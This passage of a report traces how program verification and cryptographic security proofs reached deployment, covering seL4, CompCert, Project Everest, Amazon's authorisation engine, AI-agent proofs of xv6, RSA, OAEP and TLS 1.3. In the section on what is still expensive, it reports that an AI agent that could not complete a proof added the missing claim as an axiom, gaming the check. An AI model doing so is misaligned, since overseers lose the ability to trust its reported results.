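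Most software has none of these advantages. Hillel Wayne, who teaches formal methods, argues in *There Was No Formal Methods Winter* (Computer Things, 2021) that companies compare proof with reviews, tests and safer programming languages, and choose whatever removes the most errors for the money. A messaging app that crashes once a week but runs three times faster may be the better product. Wayne expects proof to remain a minority practice even after it has spread as far as it can. General-purpose software with thorough proofs, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler, appeared only in the 2000s, about 40 years after Floyd's paper.

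## Verified operating systems, compilers and cloud software

In 1979 De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that nobody would ever verify a working system. Thirty years later, a group in Sydney finished proving an operating-system kernel correct. Since then a browser maker, two cloud companies and a few suppliers of safety-critical equipment have deployed verified software. For most of that time such proofs took years of expert labour, but AI has greatly reduced the work since 2025.

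### What a proof of a whole program covers

These projects extend Floyd and Hoare's method from single loops to everything a program does. The theorem is usually that the code, on any input, does only what the specification allows. A program called the checker confirms every step of the proof, but somebody still has to read the theorem to make sure it is the right one to prove.

The theorem also depends on assumptions. The checker must be sound, meaning that it never accepts a false statement. If the proof is about source code, the compiler must translate that code faithfully into machine instructions. The processor, memory and disk must behave like the proof's mathematical model of them. In their survey *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023, last revised January 2026) stress that a proof shows only that a program meets a particular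 specification under a set of hypotheses, so they never call a program "bug-free".

### seL4

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine. It decides which program runs and keeps programs out of each other's memory, so an error there can undo every other protection. A microkernel does little more than this, and leaves file storage and most device drivers to ordinary programs. In about 2004, Gerwin Klein, Gernot Heiser and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research institute, started work on verifying a microkernel called seL4. They completed the proof in 2009.

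They described the kernel at several levels of detail, from an abstract specification down to the C code. To connect two levels, they defined a relation R between abstract states and concrete ones, and proved the following for every step of the code:

if R(a, c) holds and the code moves from c to c′, then the specification allows a move from a to some a′ for which R(a′, c′) holds

If the relation holds when the kernel starts, it holds after any number of steps, so the code can never do something the specification forbids. For example, when the kernel chooses which thread, or task, to run next, the abstract specification lets it pick any thread that is ready. Suppose the code keeps a queue of threads for each priority and takes the first thread from the highest-priority queue that isn't empty. The proof then needs an invariant that the queues contain only ready threads. Code that never ran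 some threads would also satisfy the abstract specification, so this theorem does not guarantee that every thread gets a turn.

*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the kernel's size as 8,700 lines of C and about 600 of assembly. The proof ran to roughly 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, whereas designing and writing the kernel had taken about two. Huang and colleagues list 31.2 person-years, perhaps because they count later proofs about security. Testing and automated analysis had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof found another 144.

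seL4's original proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code and hardware were correct. Researchers later extended the proof to the compiled program, so it no longer relied on the compiler. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes other limits. The verified kernel runs on a single processor core and checks for interrupts only at a few points. The proof excludes devices that write directly to memory, assumes that the hardware translates memory addresses correctly, and does not cover timing. In 2018 researchers published Meltdown, an attack that used timing to read protected memory on many Intel processors. seL4's developers had to add a defence against it, although no step of their proof was wrong.

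### HACMS: attacking a verified helicopter

seL4's owners released it as open-source software in July 2014. One of its first demanding users was HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme that DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Its engineers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. On the helicopter they used seL4 to separate critical functions such as flight control from less trusted ones.

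DARPA hired professional hackers to attack the vehicles. At the start of the programme, they could easily have taken over the helicopter. In the summer of 2015, they had six weeks with the rebuilt version and started with control of one non-critical part, but they could not break out of that part or disrupt the rest of the helicopter.

Six weeks of failed attacks test the proof's assumptions, including those about the hardware, but cannot show that no attack exists. The quadcopter's new design, which divided up its software, also contributed to the result. An intruder who broke into any part of the old software could reach all of it, so the division would have helped even with an unproven kernel.

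Based on these trials, the earliest reasonable date for seL4's first deployment is 2014 or 2015. The date would be later if deployment required a product in daily service.

### CompCert and the search for its bugs

Xavier Leroy of INRIA, the French national institute for computing research, began CompCert, a compiler for C, in 2005. He and his colleagues proved that if a source program has no undefined behaviour, such as reading past the end of an array, any machine code CompCert produces from it visibly does only what the source allows. The compiler translates in stages through a series of intermediate languages. Leroy and colleagues proved each stage correct separately, with arguments much like the one for seL4, and then combined the results. Huang and colleagues put the project at 135,000 lines and six person-years.

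Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah ran the best independent test, published in 2011 as *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, and checked whether the results differed. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers and found errors in every compiler they tested.

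CompCert also had errors, but as with Intel's Core i7, they were all outside the proof. Some were in the early stages that read the source text, which Leroy's team had not yet verified. Another arose because the model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on how large a number can fit inside an instruction. After the developers corrected these errors, Yang and colleagues tested the development version for about six years of processor time. It was the only compiler they tested that they never found generating wrong code.

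The German company AbsInt began selling CompCert in 2015, the best available date for its first deployment. The engine maker MTU later used it to compile control software for emergency generators at nuclear power stations. CompCert remains a specialist product, partly because the code it generates runs somewhat slower than code from the leading free compilers at their highest optimisation settings.

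### Project Everest: scoring a five-year plan

Project Everest set out its goals at the start, so we can compare them with the outcome. Microsoft Research funded it in 2016, with five years of milestones, to build verified replacements for the software behind HTTPS, the system that secures web connections. About 25 researchers and engineers signed up. *Project Everest* (Brzuska, Fromherz and colleagues, 2025) is a retrospective by members of the team. HTTPS relies on a protocol called TLS. In the TLS handshake, two computers agree on secret keys, and the record layer then encrypts the data they exchange.

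| Planned in 2016 | Outcome by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cryptographic algorithms as fast as existing ones | Done, and in use in Firefox, the Linux kernel and Python |
| Code to read and check the certificates that identify websites | Proof about the certificate format, but no efficient C code |
| TLS | Record layer proven, proof of the handshake code unfinished |
| HTTPS itself | Not attempted |

The first deployment came in November 2017, within two years of the programme's start, when Firefox included one of the algorithms. Python adopted many more, but only after a researcher found a security flaw in its existing code in 2022, by which time the programme's five years were over.

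One of the team's most widely used results, a tool called EverParse, was not in the plan. It generates verified code for reading incoming messages, because attackers often exploit errors in such code. Since 2021 Microsoft's Azure cloud has used it to check the outer headers of every message that passes through its virtual network. For this, EverParse generates 30,000 lines of C from about 5,000 lines of specification. The product teams would accept a slowdown of at most 2 per cent, and some of the new code ran faster than the old.

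The team had aimed to build components that customers could adopt one at a time, and Brzuska and colleagues think this mattered perhaps even more than they had expected. Different customers picked different parts. Mozilla's engineers could copy a few files of readable C into their own code, and could maintain them by hand if the researchers disappeared. Microsoft used the project's TLS handshake in a new networking library for a while, before its proof was finished, and then switched to Microsoft's standard implementation. Customers also asked for things the team had not modelled. Before Python could use the algorithms, the team had to revise the code and proofs to allow for the computer running out of memory.

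Keeping the proofs working took a lot of work. The team was still developing its proof language, F\*, during the project. The cryptography group stayed on an old version of F\* in 2017 and 2018 because it was changing too fast, and catching up took nearly a year. One member spent over six months verifying a doubly linked list, a structure programmers normally write in an afternoon. The team also found 26 soundness bugs in F\* itself, each of which could in principle have let it accept a false theorem. Brzuska and colleagues say that most such bugs arise only in odd programs that typical users rarely write, and much of the project's code has run for years without incident.

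### Amazon's authorisation engine

An authorisation engine checks every request to Amazon's cloud services against the customer's rules and allows or denies it. It does this more than a billion times a second. After about a decade, Amazon's engineers were finding it hard to be sure that a change to the engine would not alter some customer's results. In 2019 they decided to build a replacement and prove it correct, as Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues describe in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*.

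The engine allows a request only if at least one matching rule allows it and none denies it. Most of the difficulty lay in deciding exactly when a rule matches, because the new engine had to reproduce the old one's behaviour, including its undocumented quirks. The team worked out a specification from the old code and its documentation, and proved that it had 52 expected properties. They wrote the new engine in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and translated it into Java so that engineers who did not know Dafny could review it. The program has 2,751 lines and needed 11,570 lines of specification and proof, or about 4 for each line of program, a far lower ratio than seL4's.

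Only a third of the four years' effort went into specification, proof and programming. Another third went into the translator and the rest into testing. Throughout 2023 the team ran the old and new engines on live requests and compared their answers, starting with 0.1 per cent of requests and eventually covering all of them. The comparison exposed rare cases that the specification had missed. The team needed eight versions to reach one that agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests.

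Amazon switched over in early 2024 without incident, and the new engine made decisions three times faster. An ordinary rewrite might also have been faster than ten-year-old code, but the proof let engineers optimise aggressively and still know that the program met its specification.

| Project | Began | Demonstration | First deployment | Routine use in its field | Years from start to deployment |
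|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | About 2004 | 2009 | 2014–15 | No | 10 to 11 |
| CompCert | 2005 | About 2008 | 2015 | No | 10 |
| Everest's cryptography | 2016 | 2017 | 2017 | Partly | 1 |
| Amazon's engine | 2019 | By 2023 | 2024 | No | About 5 |

The underlying method took at least 47 years from Floyd's 1967 paper to reach its first deployment in a general-purpose kernel or compiler. The shorter figures are more useful to someone starting a project now, but the last two understate the time required because they leave out earlier work. F\* dates from 2011, some of the Everest team had been verifying TLS since about 2010, and Amazon could start with a language that other researchers had spent years developing.

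### How many verified systems are in use

Huang and colleagues searched the literature, sent a questionnaire to programmers and researchers, and identified 65 candidates. Their table lists 32 systems that are both verified and deployed: eight operating systems or parts of them, six compilers, five libraries, four aircraft, naval or air-traffic systems, four network applications, two transport systems, and one each in nuclear power, databases and verification tools. They count a system as deployed if anyone can download it, so some of the 32 may have few users. The list is also incomplete, since companies do not always publish what they verify.

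The table gives the effort for 24 of the systems. The median is two person-years, but the effort ranges from three months for a conference-management website to 250 person-years for the protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Many of the projects that took less effort are small or prove only a few properties, such as that users cannot see each other's private data.

Huang and colleagues consider it settled that industry can use formal verification. For ordinary software, the open questions are how large a system a team can handle, how much training its members need and how much verification adds to the cost. They caution that tools described as "automatic" still need people to write specifications and to try again when a proof attempt fails. A failed attempt means that the tool could not decide whether the program is correct, not that the program is wrong.

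### AI-written proofs

Proof is an unusually good task for a language model because a checker rejects every wrong answer, so the model can make thousands of bad attempts without risk to the result. In September 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a benchmark in which a model must write a program from a specification and prove that the program meets it. Models available at the time solved 27 per cent of the tasks in Lean, a widely used proof language. In May 2026 Yao reported in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that GPT-5.4 solved 95 per cent of a set of 423 of these tasks. Much of the gain came from letting the model work as an agent that could search a library of known theorems and revise its proof up to 50 times.

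Those tasks are mostly single functions. Zhang and colleagues tested a model on theorems from seL4 itself, using one small enough for a company to run on its own computers. It proved 51.67 per cent of 660 theorems, while GPT-4 had proved 27.06 per cent of a different selection in earlier work. The small model had trained on other parts of the seL4 proof, so it might do worse on a new kernel.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, using 43 whole software projects with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent, based on GPT-5.5, proved 87.3 per cent of the specifications but completed only 27 of the projects. The specifications it missed tended to depend on invariants shared across a whole project, which the agent never found. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now.

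The largest result so far is a proof of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich directed teams of Claude agents, which verified the whole kernel in 102 days. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, somewhat fewer than seL4, but it does more. It runs on several cores at once, includes a file system that survives power cuts, and handles devices that write directly to memory. The proof covers the machine instructions, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

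Under one of its theorems, the only output a user can see after typing "echo hello world" is "hello world", apart from a listed set of errors. The theorem does not guarantee that any output will appear, and there is no proof that one program cannot spy on another. The work exposed ten bugs in the kernel, some of which could crash it, and one in a search program that comes with it.

If both researchers had worked on nothing else, the project would have taken about half a person-year, compared with 20 for seL4. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the project also rented several cloud computers. The comparison is tilted in AI's favour, because seL4's team had to build much of its own equipment, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich are leading experts on verified systems who already knew xv6 well. But those differences are far too small to explain the whole saving.

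The agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of proof, or 190 for every line of the kernel, compared with just over 20 for seL4. A team of people could hardly have written or maintained a proof that long. When agents write the proof and a computer checks it, the main drawback of its length is that a full check takes 81 minutes.

### What is still expensive

People still have to decide what to prove. The xv6 agents repeatedly wrote specifications full of low-level detail, such as the bytes on the disk, and then could not finish the proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to make them introduce more abstract concepts, such as files and directories. The pair typed 6,058 prompts, totalling about 160,000 words. Most were short requests to prove something, and the long ones gave design decisions.

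A proof checker does not verify that a theorem states what people intended. At one stage the agents had proved that the file system survived crashes, but the theorem was worthless because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. On another task, an agent could not complete a proof because the kernel had a bug, so it added the missing claim as an axiom. An automatic report of all axioms revealed the addition. To be sure what the main theorem means, a reader would have to understand 4,627 lines of definitions and another 21,212 lines describing the processor.

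Ye and colleagues had the same problem with their benchmark. They reviewed every specification by hand, yet agents later proved that some of the specifications or the accompanying programs contained errors. In five cases an agent also replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler, slower one that was easier to verify. The specifications didn't require speed, so these solutions were correct. Good specifications make the rest of the job easier. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of repairs to real software, models used about 63,000 fewer tokens (word fragments) per attempt when they received one.

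Describing the environment accurately also took work that no proof could replace. This task is central to the UK's Safeguarded AI programme. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared their model of the computer with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated chip. Their 77 tests revealed 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, but the model assumed that a disk carries out requests in the order it receives them, and the emulated disk did not. An early version of the model also assumed that all cores see changes to memory in the same order, which is false on most modern processors. The researchers had to correct the model and then repair the proofs that depended on it.

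Agents have made it easier to repair proofs after code changes. Any change to xv6 moves instructions and breaks many proofs, but in the median case agents repaired them in 35 minutes after two prompts. Later, with some supervision, an agent translated the whole proof from one proof language to another. The Everest team had found that kind of job too laborious to attempt seriously. Changes to the specifications were much slower, because strengthening one could mean revising many others. The researchers often discovered what was missing one failed proof at a time, and each round took about an hour.

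## Public-key cryptography and security proofs

The proofs of seL4 and xv6 show that a program does what its specification allows. Cryptographers instead want to prove that an attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can't read a secret message. Public-key encryption, which lets people who have never met send each other secrets, began without such proofs. It took about 13 years to get from its founding paper to a product and nearly 20 to reach web browsers. Theorists started a separate programme of security proofs in 1982, which took about 15 years to influence what people used.

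### Agreeing on a key in public

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, often by courier or registered post. In *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), Diffie and Hellman pointed out that this would not work for large networks. A network of n users contains (n² − n)/2 pairs, so 1,000 users would need 499,500 keys. Diffie and Hellman proposed a way for two strangers to create a shared key over a line that anyone can tap.

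The method relies on remainders. The expression "a mod q" means the remainder after dividing a by q. Suppose everybody knows the prime number 17 and the base 3:

1. Alice picks a secret number, 6, and sends Bob 3⁶ mod 17 = 15.
2. Bob picks a secret number, 7, and sends Alice 3⁷ mod 17 = 11.
3. Alice computes 11⁶ mod 17 = 8.
4. Bob computes 15⁷ mod 17 = 8.

Both have computed 3 to the power 6 × 7, mod 17, which is 8, and they can use that as their key. An eavesdropper sees 17, 3, 15 and 11, and has to work out which power of 3 gives 15 or 11, mod 17. That is easy with a prime as small as 17, but it quickly gets harder as the prime gets longer. For a 200-bit prime, Diffie and Hellman calculated that each of Alice's steps would take at most 400 multiplications, whereas the best method they knew for recovering her secret number would take about 10³⁰ operations. Mathematicians have since found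 faster methods, and systems of this kind now use primes of at least 2,048 bits.

Diffie and Hellman could not prove that an eavesdropper has to recover a secret number to find the key, but they saw no other way. They hoped that theory would eventually supply such proofs, "changing this ancient art into a science".

They also described a public-key cryptosystem, in which each person publishes one key for encrypting messages and keeps another secret for decrypting them, but they had no practical example. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found one in 1977, now known as RSA. The owner of the keys multiplies two secret primes to get n, and publishes n and an exponent e. Anyone can encrypt a message m as mᵉ mod n. The owner decrypts the result by raising it to another power, d, which only someone who knows the two primes can easily find. If the primes are 3 and 11, then n is 33,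 and e = 3 and d = 7 work. The message 4 is encrypted as 4³ mod 33 = 31, and decrypted as 31⁷ mod 33 = 4.

### From a journal to the browser

British government cryptographers were the first to conceive of public-key cryptography. McCurley (1998), in *Merkle, Diffie, Hellman*, cites a then newly declassified paper according to which James Ellis had the idea in 1970 and Clifford Cocks invented a special case of RSA in 1973. Nobody outside the secret agencies could build on this work, so this report dates the public programme from 1976. The first reactions to Diffie and Hellman's paper were mixed. J. S. Joel, in a review reproduced in the course notes *Some Quotes*, reported being "unconvinced" by their techniques.

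The first deployment came 13 years after the founding paper, in Lotus Notes, an office program released in 1989 that used RSA, though American military telephones may have used public-key methods a year or two earlier. Netscape added SSL, a protocol for encrypting web connections, to its browser in 1994 and 1995. Online shopping made public-key encryption routine by the end of the decade, but most web pages remained unencrypted until about 2017.

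Patents and export rules probably account for some of the delay. MIT's patent on RSA ran from 1983 to 2000 and Stanford's patent on key exchange ran from 1980 to 1997, so American developers needed licences. The US government also restricted the export of strong encryption, which it classed as a weapon. After Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free email encryption program, in 1991, RSA's owners accused him of infringing their patent, and prosecutors investigated him for three years over the program's export.

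US export rules weakened web encryption more than they delayed it. Netscape gave foreign customers a version with 40-bit keys. There are only about a trillion such keys, and in 1995 a French student found one in eight days by trying them in turn. Browsers and servers kept supporting the weak ciphers long after the government relaxed the rules. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Cryptographic Agility and Interoperability* (2017), Steven Bellovin of Columbia University blamed these ciphers for many of the errors in web encryption more than 15 years later.

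The larger cause of the delay was a lack of customers. Few people in the 1980s had reason to send a secret to a stranger by computer, and the main American internet backbone restricted commercial traffic until the early 1990s. Banks and governments had secrets to send, but they could use couriers. Public-key encryption reached browsers almost immediately once shops wanted to take card numbers over the web.

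### What a security proof shows

Plain RSA always encrypts the same message to the same result. An attacker who suspects a message is either "buy" or "sell" can encrypt both words with the public key and see which one matches. An attacker can also alter a message without reading it. In the example above, multiplying the encrypted message 31 by 2³ gives 17 (mod 33), which decrypts to 8. An attacker who persuades the owner to decrypt the harmless-looking 17 can then halve the answer to recover the original message, 4.

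An encryption function that is hard to reverse in general might still be easy to reverse for English sentences, or might reveal part of a message. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, compared using such a function to covering one's face with a handkerchief, since close friends will still recognise the wearer and strangers can see the wearer's height and hair colour. Goldwasser and Micali wanted people to be able to play poker by telephone, and a scheme that leaked even the colour of a card would ruin the game.

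They therefore began by defining security. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a stockbroker's client is buying, and 60 per cent of the client's orders are to buy. An attacker who always guesses "buy" will be right 60 per cent of the time without seeing the encrypted order. The scheme is secure if seeing it doesn't help the attacker guess better. More generally, take any yes-or-no fact that is easy to compute from the message and is true with probability p (at least one half). No attacker with realistic computing power should be able to guess it correctly with probability above p + ε, where ε is negligibly small.

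No scheme that always encrypts a message the same way can meet this definition, so Goldwasser and Micali added randomness. Their scheme encrypts one bit at a time. With n = 21, the product of 3 and 7, the sender encrypts a 0 by picking a random number that shares no factor with 21 and squaring it (mod 21), which gives 1, 4 or 16. To encrypt a 1, the sender also multiplies the square by 5 (mod 21), which gives 5, 17 or 20. The recipient, who knows the factors, divides by 3. A remainder of 1 means the bit was 0, and a remainder of 2 means it was 1. When n has hundreds of digits, nobody knows a fast way to tell the two groups apart without knowing the factors of n. Carl Friedrich Gauss had discussed this problem in 1801.

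The proof shows that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve Gauss's problem:

1. Suppose an attacker has a program that guesses encrypted bits correctly 51 per cent of the time, whichever bit the sender encrypted.
2. Take a number x that belongs to one of the two groups, without knowing which.
3. Multiply x by the square of a random number. The result is a random member of the same group as x, so the program cannot distinguish it from an ordinary encrypted bit. Run the program on it and note the guess.
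4. Repeat step 3 with 100,000 random numbers. About 51,000 of the guesses will be right, so the majority almost certainly identifies the group.

If telling the groups apart is hard, no such program can exist. Cryptographers call this kind of argument a reduction. Its conclusion is conditional, because nobody has proved that the underlying problem is hard. A reduction lets people base their trust in a new scheme on the difficulty of an old problem that many mathematicians have tried to solve.

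### Making the proofs practical

Goldwasser and Micali's scheme encrypts each bit as a number as long as the key, so a 1,024-bit key makes a message 1,024 times as long. It also protects only against eavesdroppers. By the early 1990s theorists had defined stronger security, against an attacker who can get any other encrypted message decrypted. They had schemes that met this definition, but *Random Oracles are Practical* (Bellare and Rogaway, 1993) called them "prohibitively inefficient". One reason was that theorists preferred to build from the simplest possible components, while engineers already had fast and powerful ones.

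A hash function scrambles any input into a short, random-looking output. Nobody had a formal definition that covered everything engineers expected of it. Bellare and Rogaway proposed designing a scheme as if everyone, including the attacker, could consult a "random oracle", an imaginary device that gives a random answer to each new question and the same answer whenever someone repeats a question. The designer proves the scheme secure in this setting, then replaces the oracle with a real hash function.

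In one of their schemes, the sender picks a random number r, encrypts r with RSA, and masks the message with the oracle's answer to r. To anyone who hasn't asked the oracle about r, the mask is completely random, so the masked message reveals nothing. An attacker who does ask about r must have recovered it from its RSA encryption. Someone who wanted to break RSA could therefore run the attacker's program, watch its queries to the oracle, and encrypt each one to see whether it is r. So breaking the scheme is about as hard as breaking RSA. The encrypted message is only one RSA number longer than the original.

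No proof justifies the last step, replacing the oracle with a real hash function. A real hash function has a short public description, so it cannot be truly random, and Bellare and Rogaway stressed that they trusted the step from experience. In 1994 they published a more compact scheme, OAEP (Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding), which mixes the message with random bits so that the result fits into a single RSA number.

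### The race over RSA padding

By then RSA's users already had a way to add randomness. Under an industry standard called PKCS #1, they put a fixed marker and random bytes in front of a message before encrypting it. This padding seemed to deal with the known weaknesses, but it had no security proof. SSL adopted it, so web encryption depended on it while the method with a proof was still mostly in research papers.

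In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher of Bell Labs found a way to attack the PKCS #1 standard. Some servers sent a distinctive error message when a decrypted message had the wrong format. By sending many altered versions of an intercepted message and noting which ones caused the error, an attacker could gradually work out the original. Bleichenbacher, Kaliski and Staddon (1998), in *Recent Results on PKCS #1*, estimated that this would take about a million attempts for a 1,024-bit key. The attack was more plausible against web servers, which might well answer a million connection requests, than against people answering email. The three researchers knew of no attack on a real system, and suppliers were already distributing corrections.

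Theorists had defined security against this sort of attacker years earlier, when it might have seemed unrealistic to assume that anyone would decrypt messages for an enemy. Bleichenbacher showed that a server could inadvertently help an attacker decrypt messages, even if each reply revealed only one bit of information. RSA Laboratories had already announced in late 1997 that its next standard would support OAEP, but the attack made the change urgent. In October 1998, *PKCS #1* (Kaliski and Staddon, 1998) recommended OAEP for all new applications and kept the old padding only for compatibility.

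Despite the recommendation, TLS, the successor to SSL, kept the old padding for compatibility, with changes meant to hide the errors. In 2017 researchers found that variants of Bleichenbacher's attack still worked against major websites, including Facebook. OAEP did better elsewhere. Visa and Mastercard included it in a 1997 system for card payments, which is a reasonable date for the first deployment of a proved scheme, although few shoppers ever used that system. In *Strengthening Security of RSA-OAEP*, Boldyreva (2009) described OAEP as one of the few public-key encryption schemes that were both standardised and widely deployed.

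In 2000, Victor Shoup of IBM discovered that the proof used to recommend OAEP was incomplete. Bellare and Rogaway had correctly proved that OAEP has a certain technical property, but they had only asserted that this property implied security against an attacker who can get messages decrypted. Shoup found, in *OAEP Reconsidered*, that nobody had proved this implication. The argument depended on imitating the owner's decryption without the secret key, by looking through all the questions that anyone had put to the oracle. But that list included the questions the sender asked while encrypting the target message, which an attacker doesn't get to see. The proof therefore covered only an attacker who loses access to decryption before the target message arrives.

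Shoup also proved that no standard argument could close the gap for every encryption function that might be used with OAEP. OAEP is secure with RSA, but only because of a special feature of RSA's arithmetic, so "essentially by accident, rather than by design". Shoup showed this for the exponent 3, and four other cryptographers soon extended the result to all exponents.

The new proof was also weak in practice. *How to Encrypt Properly with RSA* (Pointcheval, 2002) explains that it turns an attack on OAEP into a much slower attack on RSA, because the work grows with the square of the number of oracle queries. For a 1,024-bit key, the proof rules out only attacks that take fewer than about 2⁴⁰ steps. A computer doing a billion steps a second would finish that many in 18 minutes. Pointcheval, one of the four researchers who wrote the proof, adds that no such attack is known. To get a meaningful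 guarantee from the proof, users would have needed keys longer than 4,096 bits. Other schemes had tighter proofs, including one Pointcheval had helped to design, but OAEP was already the standard.

### The dispute over what proofs are worth

Researchers began to expect security proofs before standards bodies did. In the late 1990s, Bellare recalled in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security* that only theoreticians had known much about provable security a few years earlier. By the mid-2000s, the security engineer Eric Rescorla was calling such proofs "de rigeur" for new cryptosystems, in a passage quoted in the blog post *On Provable Security*.

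Rescorla was describing a paper by the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, two critics of the practice. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007), they argue that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics is often of limited relevance to cryptography and produces confusing and misleading papers. OAEP had several of the problems that worry them. Experts relied on a faulty proof for six years, and the replacement proof guaranteed almost nothing for keys of the size people used. A proof can also use a definition that leaves out something real attackers can do. In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, a review of fifteen years of their own criticism, Koblitz and Menezes give the example of side channels, which are leaks such as the time a computation takes or the wording of an error message. In 2001 it emerged that OAEP itself was open to attack if a program revealed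 which of its internal checks had failed.

The theorist Oded Goldreich replied that it felt ridiculous to have to answer such a claim, and accused Koblitz and Menezes of misunderstanding 25 years of research. *The Random Oracle Model*, a commentary hosted by the University of Waterloo, defends the proofs more usefully by observing that nobody had broken a practical protocol that had a random-oracle proof and used a good hash function. Theorists have constructed schemes that are secure with an oracle and insecure with every real hash function, but only by designing them to fail. Koblitz and Menezes agree with the defenders on this point. Their 2015 retrospective, *The random oracle model*, finds no evidence that needing a random oracle indicates a real weakness, and gives examples where attempts to avoid one made a protocol less secure.

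The history of the two padding schemes gives some support to each side. An attack covered by the theorists' definition of security broke the standard that had no proof. The scheme designed to meet that definition survived even though its proof was incomplete, which suggests that thinking carefully about what attackers can do was worth at least as much as the proof.

### TLS 1.3

A protocol such as TLS combines encryption, signatures and key exchange, and the combination can be insecure even when each part is secure. Bellovin told the National Academies' workshop that researchers found a new attack on the oldest cryptographic protocol in the open literature 18 years after its publication in 1978. Researchers also found attacks on the early versions of SSL and TLS after their release, and engineers repaired the flaws in each version in the next one.

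The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, reversed this order for TLS 1.3. It published 28 drafts between April 2014 and August 2018, and researchers analysed many of them while the design could still change. Bhargavan's *Formal Methods for Cryptography* lists studies of eight of the drafts, from draft 5 in 2015 to draft 21 in 2017. Many of these studies contained handwritten proofs, and others used software to search for attacks or check proofs. In 2016 one team found that a proposed way for users to identify themselves after connecting would have let an attacker impersonate them, and the designers changed it. TLS 1.3 also dropped RSA encryption for exchanging keys, and with it the padding that Bleichenbacher had attacked. Every full TLS 1.3 connection uses a key exchange derived from Diffie and Hellman's method.

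Bhargavan, who worked on several of these analyses, found that security depended on details such as the order in which the protocol derives its keys, and that designers could seldom wait months for someone to adapt a proof. The proofs also relied on assumptions that nobody had checked. TLS 1.3 derives its keys with HMAC, which uses a hash function to combine a secret key with a message. In some places the protocol puts the secret where the message normally goes, and one analysis assumed that HMAC remains secure when used this way. A proof of this appeared only in 2023, five years after the standard, according to *Thriving in Between Theory and Practice* (Backendal and Haller, 2024). The proof confirmed that the assumption holds for the ways people use HMAC in practice.

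TLS 1.3 is the clearest case of security proofs shaping a major standard before its release, which came 36 years after Goldwasser and Micali's paper. Bhargavan reports that designers of new protocols now often have to provide proofs, as with the IETF's standard for encrypted group messaging.

### Preparing for quantum computers

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could quickly factor numbers and recover the secret numbers in Diffie and Hellman's method. No such machine existed, but his result meant that nearly all public-key encryption would eventually need replacing. Attackers can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once they have the machine.

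The main replacement comes from work by Miklós Ajtai in 1996 and Oded Regev in 2005. In Regev's problem, learning with errors, the task is to solve a set of equations whose right-hand sides are slightly wrong. An example is the pair 5x + 2y ≈ 9 and 4x + 6y ≈ 7 (mod 17), where each right-hand side is off by at most 1. One solution is x = 3 and y = 5, which makes both left-hand sides equal 8. If the equations were exact, school algebra would solve them. With small errors and hundreds of unknowns, nobody knows a fast method, even for a quantum computer. Regev also gave a reduction, showing that anyone who could solve random examples of this problem could use a quantum computer to solve the hardest cases of certain older problems about grids of points.

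The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited proposals in 2016 and published its first three main standards in August 2024. One of them, ML-KEM, is a key-exchange method based on a variant of Regev's problem. The competition also showed how much a security proof depends on its assumption. The security argument for SIKE, another candidate, assumed that a newer problem was hard. In July 2022, while SIKE was still under consideration, two Belgian researchers showed that the problem wasn't hard by breaking SIKE in about an hour on one ordinary processor core.

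Some developers acted before the standards were final. In 2023 the messaging service Signal introduced the PQXDH protocol, which adds a quantum-resistant key to its existing key exchange so that an attacker would have to defeat both. Bhargavan and colleagues analysed it and found two weaknesses in the written design. Signal's software already avoided one, and the encryption method it used prevented the other. Specifying the protocol, finding the problems, correcting the design and proving the new version secure took one month in total.

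Chrome began using quantum-resistant key exchange by default in 2024, and both Chrome and Firefox now include verified code for ML-KEM. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, reported in October 2025 that more than half of its traffic from human visitors used quantum-resistant key exchange. The move to quantum-resistant digital signatures, which prove a website's identity, has been much slower, partly because they are many times longer than existing ones.

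| Programme | Statement | Demonstration | First deployment | Routine use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption | 1976 | 1980s | 1989, perhaps 1987 | Late 1990s | 11 to 13 years |
| Security proofs for encryption | 1982 | About 1997 | About 1997 | 2000s in research, 2018 in TLS | About 15 years |
| Encryption from learning with errors | 2005 | 2016, in a Chrome trial | 2023, perhaps earlier | About 2025, for web key exchange | Up to 18 years |

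### How long an upgrade takes

Bellovin estimated in 2017 that a comprehensive cryptographic upgrade takes 12 to 15 years from the design of an algorithm to its deployment. About ten of those years are spent on engineering, certification, protocol design, coding and testing. Replacing old equipment takes another five or so for ordinary computers, less for phones and more for cars. He told the National Academies workshop that he could not see how to shorten this. The estimate excludes the years of theory that come before the algorithm is designed.

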